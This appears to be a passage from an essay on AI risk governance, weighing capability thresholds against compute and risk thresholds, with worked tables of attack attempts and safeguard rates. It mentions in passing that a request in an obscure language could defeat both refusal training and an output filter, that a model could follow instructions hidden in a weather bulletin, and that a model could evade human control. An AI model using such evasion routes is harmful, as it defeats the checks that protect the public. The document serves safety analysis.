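Despite these gaps, a company can have good reasons to act on capability tests. A breath test similarly measures one property of a driver and leaves out most of what determines whether they will crash, such as traffic and the condition of the brakes. A drunk driver on an empty lane may be less dangerous than a sober one falling asleep on a motorway. The alcohol limit is still a sensible rule because an officer can check it at the roadside in a minute, while nobody can confidently estimate a particular driver's chance of crashing.

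Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defend capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They call capabilities a "key risk factor" and "even an imperfect proxy for risk". A proxy is something people measure because they can't easily measure what they want to know. They accept that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent those people are, and how well society has prepared. But companies can test a model's capabilities far more reliably than they can estimate these other factors.

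Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds, which limit the computation used to train a model, and risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm.

| Threshold | Example | Main weakness | Use that Koessler and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, the line in the EU's AI Act | Only loosely related to risk | A first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look |
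| Capability | The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | Leaves out people, access and defences | The main trigger for safeguards |
| Risk | Cybercriminals' chance of causing a given loss must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points | Estimates are unreliable | A basis for setting capability thresholds, and one consideration among several in decisions |

### The case for the proxy

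Lawmakers could base alcohol limits for drivers on studies that compared drivers who had crashed with drivers who had passed the same spots safely. Capability thresholds for AI catastrophes cannot be based on similar studies, because there are no past cases to count.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessing frontier AI involves a more basic problem than missing statistics. Analysts can't list all the events that need probabilities, because no one has thought of some of the possible harms. By contrast, regulators assessing a new medicine may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs to treat.

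Even for the harms people have thought of, risk estimates can be too vague to use. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only "a very broad plausible range". If analysts put the yearly chance of a disaster between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000, their estimate could support either releasing the model or withholding it. Capability tests have errors too, but testers can repeat them and argue about the results.

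The lack of past events is also a problem for capability thresholds, because companies choose which capabilities to test by imagining the harms they could lead to, and they won't test for a harm nobody has imagined. But setting a threshold takes less knowledge than fully estimating risk. A company that has thought of three out of ten routes to disaster can set sound thresholds for those three, but its estimate of the total risk will be too low by an unknown amount.

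Capability tests also give a company time to prepare. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, better security won't get them back, so the company has to improve its security before it has a model worth stealing. Google DeepMind's paper on artificial general intelligence, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), follows this order. To prevent misuse, the company plans to identify dangerous capabilities early and then use security, access restrictions, monitoring and changes to the model to keep hostile people from reaching them. The plan treats access as a separate step between a capability and harm. The paper also lists mistakes and structural risks as sources of harm, but concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

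A general-purpose model's risk is hard to estimate because people use the model in many settings. Critics of risk thresholds compare such models to electricity, whose many uses no power company can foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues consider this concern valid but reply that regulators can specify which effects count. They think the case for risk thresholds is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the chain can be held accountable. A capability threshold largely avoids the problem, because the developer can test the model once and use the result for many products.

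### Deriving a threshold from a limit on risk

Older industries state how much risk they will accept. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits of this kind at the frontier AI companies.

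One recommendation is that companies define a risk threshold but not yet base every decision on it. A company would use a risk model, which traces the ways a capability could lead to harm, to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back down. After that, it would make most of its decisions by testing capabilities.

For example, suppose a government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than 1 in 10,000. Analysts divide models into three levels, A, B and C. They estimate how much each level adds to one attacker's chance of success, and that 20 people a year would try with the model's help. They multiply the two to get the added risk, then compare it with the limit to find the share of attempts that safeguards have to stop.

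| Level | Added chance of success per attempt | Added yearly risk with 20 attempts | Safeguards must stop, with 20 attempts | Safeguards must stop, with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | None | 50% |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 95% |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 95% | 99.5% |

With 20 attempts a year, the threshold for requiring safeguards belongs at level B. If the analysts are wrong and 200 people would try, it belongs at level A. If only 2 would try, a model at level B adds a risk of 1 in 50,000 and needs no safeguards. Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for focusing on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and ignoring how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict.

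The table also makes the assumptions visible. A criminologist could challenge the figure of 20, whereas outsiders have nothing to check if a company publishes only "safeguards from level B". A common limit also lets a company compare different dangers. Without one, it might set its cyberattack threshold to accept a hundred times as much risk as its biological weapons threshold without noticing.

The biggest objection to this approach is that the numbers can be manipulated. A company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards has an incentive to estimate 20 attempts instead of 200. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different assessors different steps of an attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it, so that no assessor judges the whole attack. Choosing the limit is also a problem, because it involves deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence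 is poor. Other industries offer little guidance, because the yearly probability that regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating the missing numbers with a method from insurance. In 2024, an American government programme for terrorism insurance asked insurers to estimate their losses from an invented car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Nothing like it had happened, but the description was precise enough to price. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write similar scenarios for AI, and separate groups of underwriters to estimate their probability and cost repeatedly. They expect this to correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since a frightening story may look less likely once its author has to spell out each step. They support the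 idea with a mathematical model rather than a trial, and the underwriters' estimates would still be guesses about invented events.

For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. If a model's estimated risk passed the limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or run further tests. The estimates would also provide a check when a capability threshold was in the wrong place or out of date. Raman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect". In the example, a company that can't tell whether to expect 20 attempts or 200 would require safeguards starting at level A.

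### When the proxy fails

A capability threshold works as a proxy for risk only while the other factors that link capability to harm stay roughly the same. If a company stops charging for its level B model, attempts to cause harm with it might rise from 20 a year to 200, and the risk would grow tenfold without any change in the test result. Safeguards that were adequate when the company set its threshold would then allow far too much risk.

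The proxy also fails when the capability is no longer the bottleneck, as with the fraud group that had too few staff to handle more replies. If novices with a level B model fail only because they can't do the manual work, a level C model that explains the procedure more clearly adds no further risk, and the extra safeguards add expense without any benefit. The ability to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph might matter much more, but a test of written questions won't measure it.

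A threshold also becomes less useful once every new model exceeds it. AI may be approaching this point in some areas, since leading models have already surpassed experts with doctorates at helping with virology protocols. A threshold at that level would still require safeguards for all of these models, which may be right, but it couldn't show which of two models needs stronger ones. A developer could add a higher threshold, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels. Otherwise, the developer has to compare the models' users, tools and safeguards, which is much of what a risk assessment involves.

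If companies instead compare each new model with those already on the market, they bring back the problem of releases that each look harmless but add up to a large change. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

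European transport regulators use a similar comparison, requiring that a new system pose no more risk than the state of the art. This makes sense for a railway, where the existing trains have run for years and passengers accept the danger. It makes less sense for AI, where the comparison may be with a competitor's model released last month, whose risk nobody has judged acceptable.

Some harms depend so little on a model's capabilities that no capability threshold would track them. Ziosi and colleagues cite risks to fundamental rights as an example. Raman and colleagues revised their proposals for this reason. Their first draft, in November 2024, defined intolerable misuse by capabilities alone. After a workshop and written comments, they added large-scale discrimination and economic losses from automation, which could build up slowly as companies adopt AI in important areas.

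### One assessment for each use

Because these models have many uses, Khlaaf proposes assessing each use separately. For each one, an assessor would define an operational design domain, an idea she borrowed from self-driving cars, and look for hazards inside it and for ways the system could end up outside it.

The assessor works through the domain's headings and records each hazard with its trigger and effects, then rates the risk and adds controls, as in any hazard analysis. One of Khlaaf's sample entries concerns a program that identifies skin cancer from images but was trained on too few examples of some groups. The trigger is its use on a patient who isn't white, and the effect is a greater chance of a missed cancer. She rates the hazard's severity "critical" and its likelihood "probable", the second-highest grade on each scale.

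Khlaaf compares this approach with type certification in aviation, in which regulators approve particular designs. They can certify an airliner without first devising a procedure for all vehicles. Khlaaf therefore considers it unproductive to assume that evaluators must learn to assess a general model for every conceivable task before they can assess a specific use. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a law firm's contract reader would get separate assessments, even if they used the same model.

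The comparison is convincing as an argument against broad claims of safety. Calling a model safe is about as uninformative as calling a vehicle safe without saying whether it is supposed to fly. But aviation regulators also certify engines separately from the aircraft that carry them. An engine's maker must show, for example, that the engine can take in birds without failing dangerously, and must supply installation instructions. The aircraft's maker must still show that the whole aircraft is safe. A model that thousands of companies build into their products is more like an engine than an aircraft, so the comparison leaves room for testing the model by itself, as long as somebody also assesses the product.

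The main difficulty with operational design domains is that attackers don't keep to them. An automated car can help enforce its own limits, for example by pulling over when its sensors detect heavy rain. A chatbot receives only a user's words, and a request from a nursing student may be identical to one from someone planning a poisoning. A bank could block everything except questions about payments without removing anything its customers want, but the developer of a general chatbot would lose most of its business with a similar restriction.

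Safety engineers plan for foreseeable misuse, as the maker of a drain cleaner would. But Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier models are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the software around it. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

Open-ended deployment makes this harder, because the developer can't assess products that don't exist yet. A customer such as a dental clinic with six employees can't assess its own product either, because it lacks the expertise and access to examine a language model. Sector-wide guidance would help, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST already uses profiles for areas such as finance and health care. These profiles still wouldn't cover an entirely new use.

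Khlaaf's method is more useful before release than these problems suggest, because a company could treat its own testing as an application with a declared domain. For the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, the domain would have included the condition "no route to the internet", and engineers would have had to plan for that condition failing.

### Upstream and downstream

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety is the traditional engineering job of assessing a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. Upstream safety deals with the underlying model and with dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as the model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make a bomb.

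The three engineers give Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as one example of how developers evaluate capabilities. These levels are thresholds at which a model may pose heightened risk without further safeguards. The engineers do not dismiss such work as a distraction, and they look for ways each side could use the other's methods.

A common-mode failure, an idea borrowed from downstream safety, occurs when one cause defeats several protections at once. Suppose a developer has a level C model from the table, with 20 expected attempts a year, so its safeguards must stop 95% of them. It trains the model to refuse and adds a filter that checks the answers, and each stops 90% of attempts by itself. If they fail independently, 10% of 10% get through, so together they stop 99%. But if the developer built the filter from the same model, a request in an obscure language might fool both.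 In the worst case, every attempt that beats the refusals also beats the filter, so the combination stops only 90% and the developer unknowingly misses its target.

Developers can also have information that the companies adapting their models need. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* uses the example of a language model that a company adapts to plan voyages for autonomous ships. The company's engineers know about tides and shipping lanes, but the developer is more likely to know whether the model confuses units or obeys instructions hidden in a weather bulletin. A capability score alone would be of little use to the engineers, who need to know how and when the model fails.

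The car industry has a procedure for passing on this kind of information. A supplier can develop a part, called a "safety element out of context", without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, for example that another component will cut the power if the part stops responding, and each car maker checks that its design meets them. The York engineers recognise that analysing an element this way is hard. It is harder still for a language model, which can be used in so many settings that a complete list of assumptions would be endless.

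A short list of assumptions could still help. The developer in the example could state that its threshold assumes about 20 attempts a year, no connection to laboratory equipment, and two safeguards that fail independently. A customer who wanted to connect the model to laboratory equipment would then know that the developer's result didn't cover that use.

Such a list is useful only if it is clear who has to act on it, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that these roles are less clear in frontier AI. Some companies both develop models and sell products based on them, and customers often train a model further for their own purposes. The developer's test results may not apply to the retrained model, and each company may assume that the other will repeat the tests.
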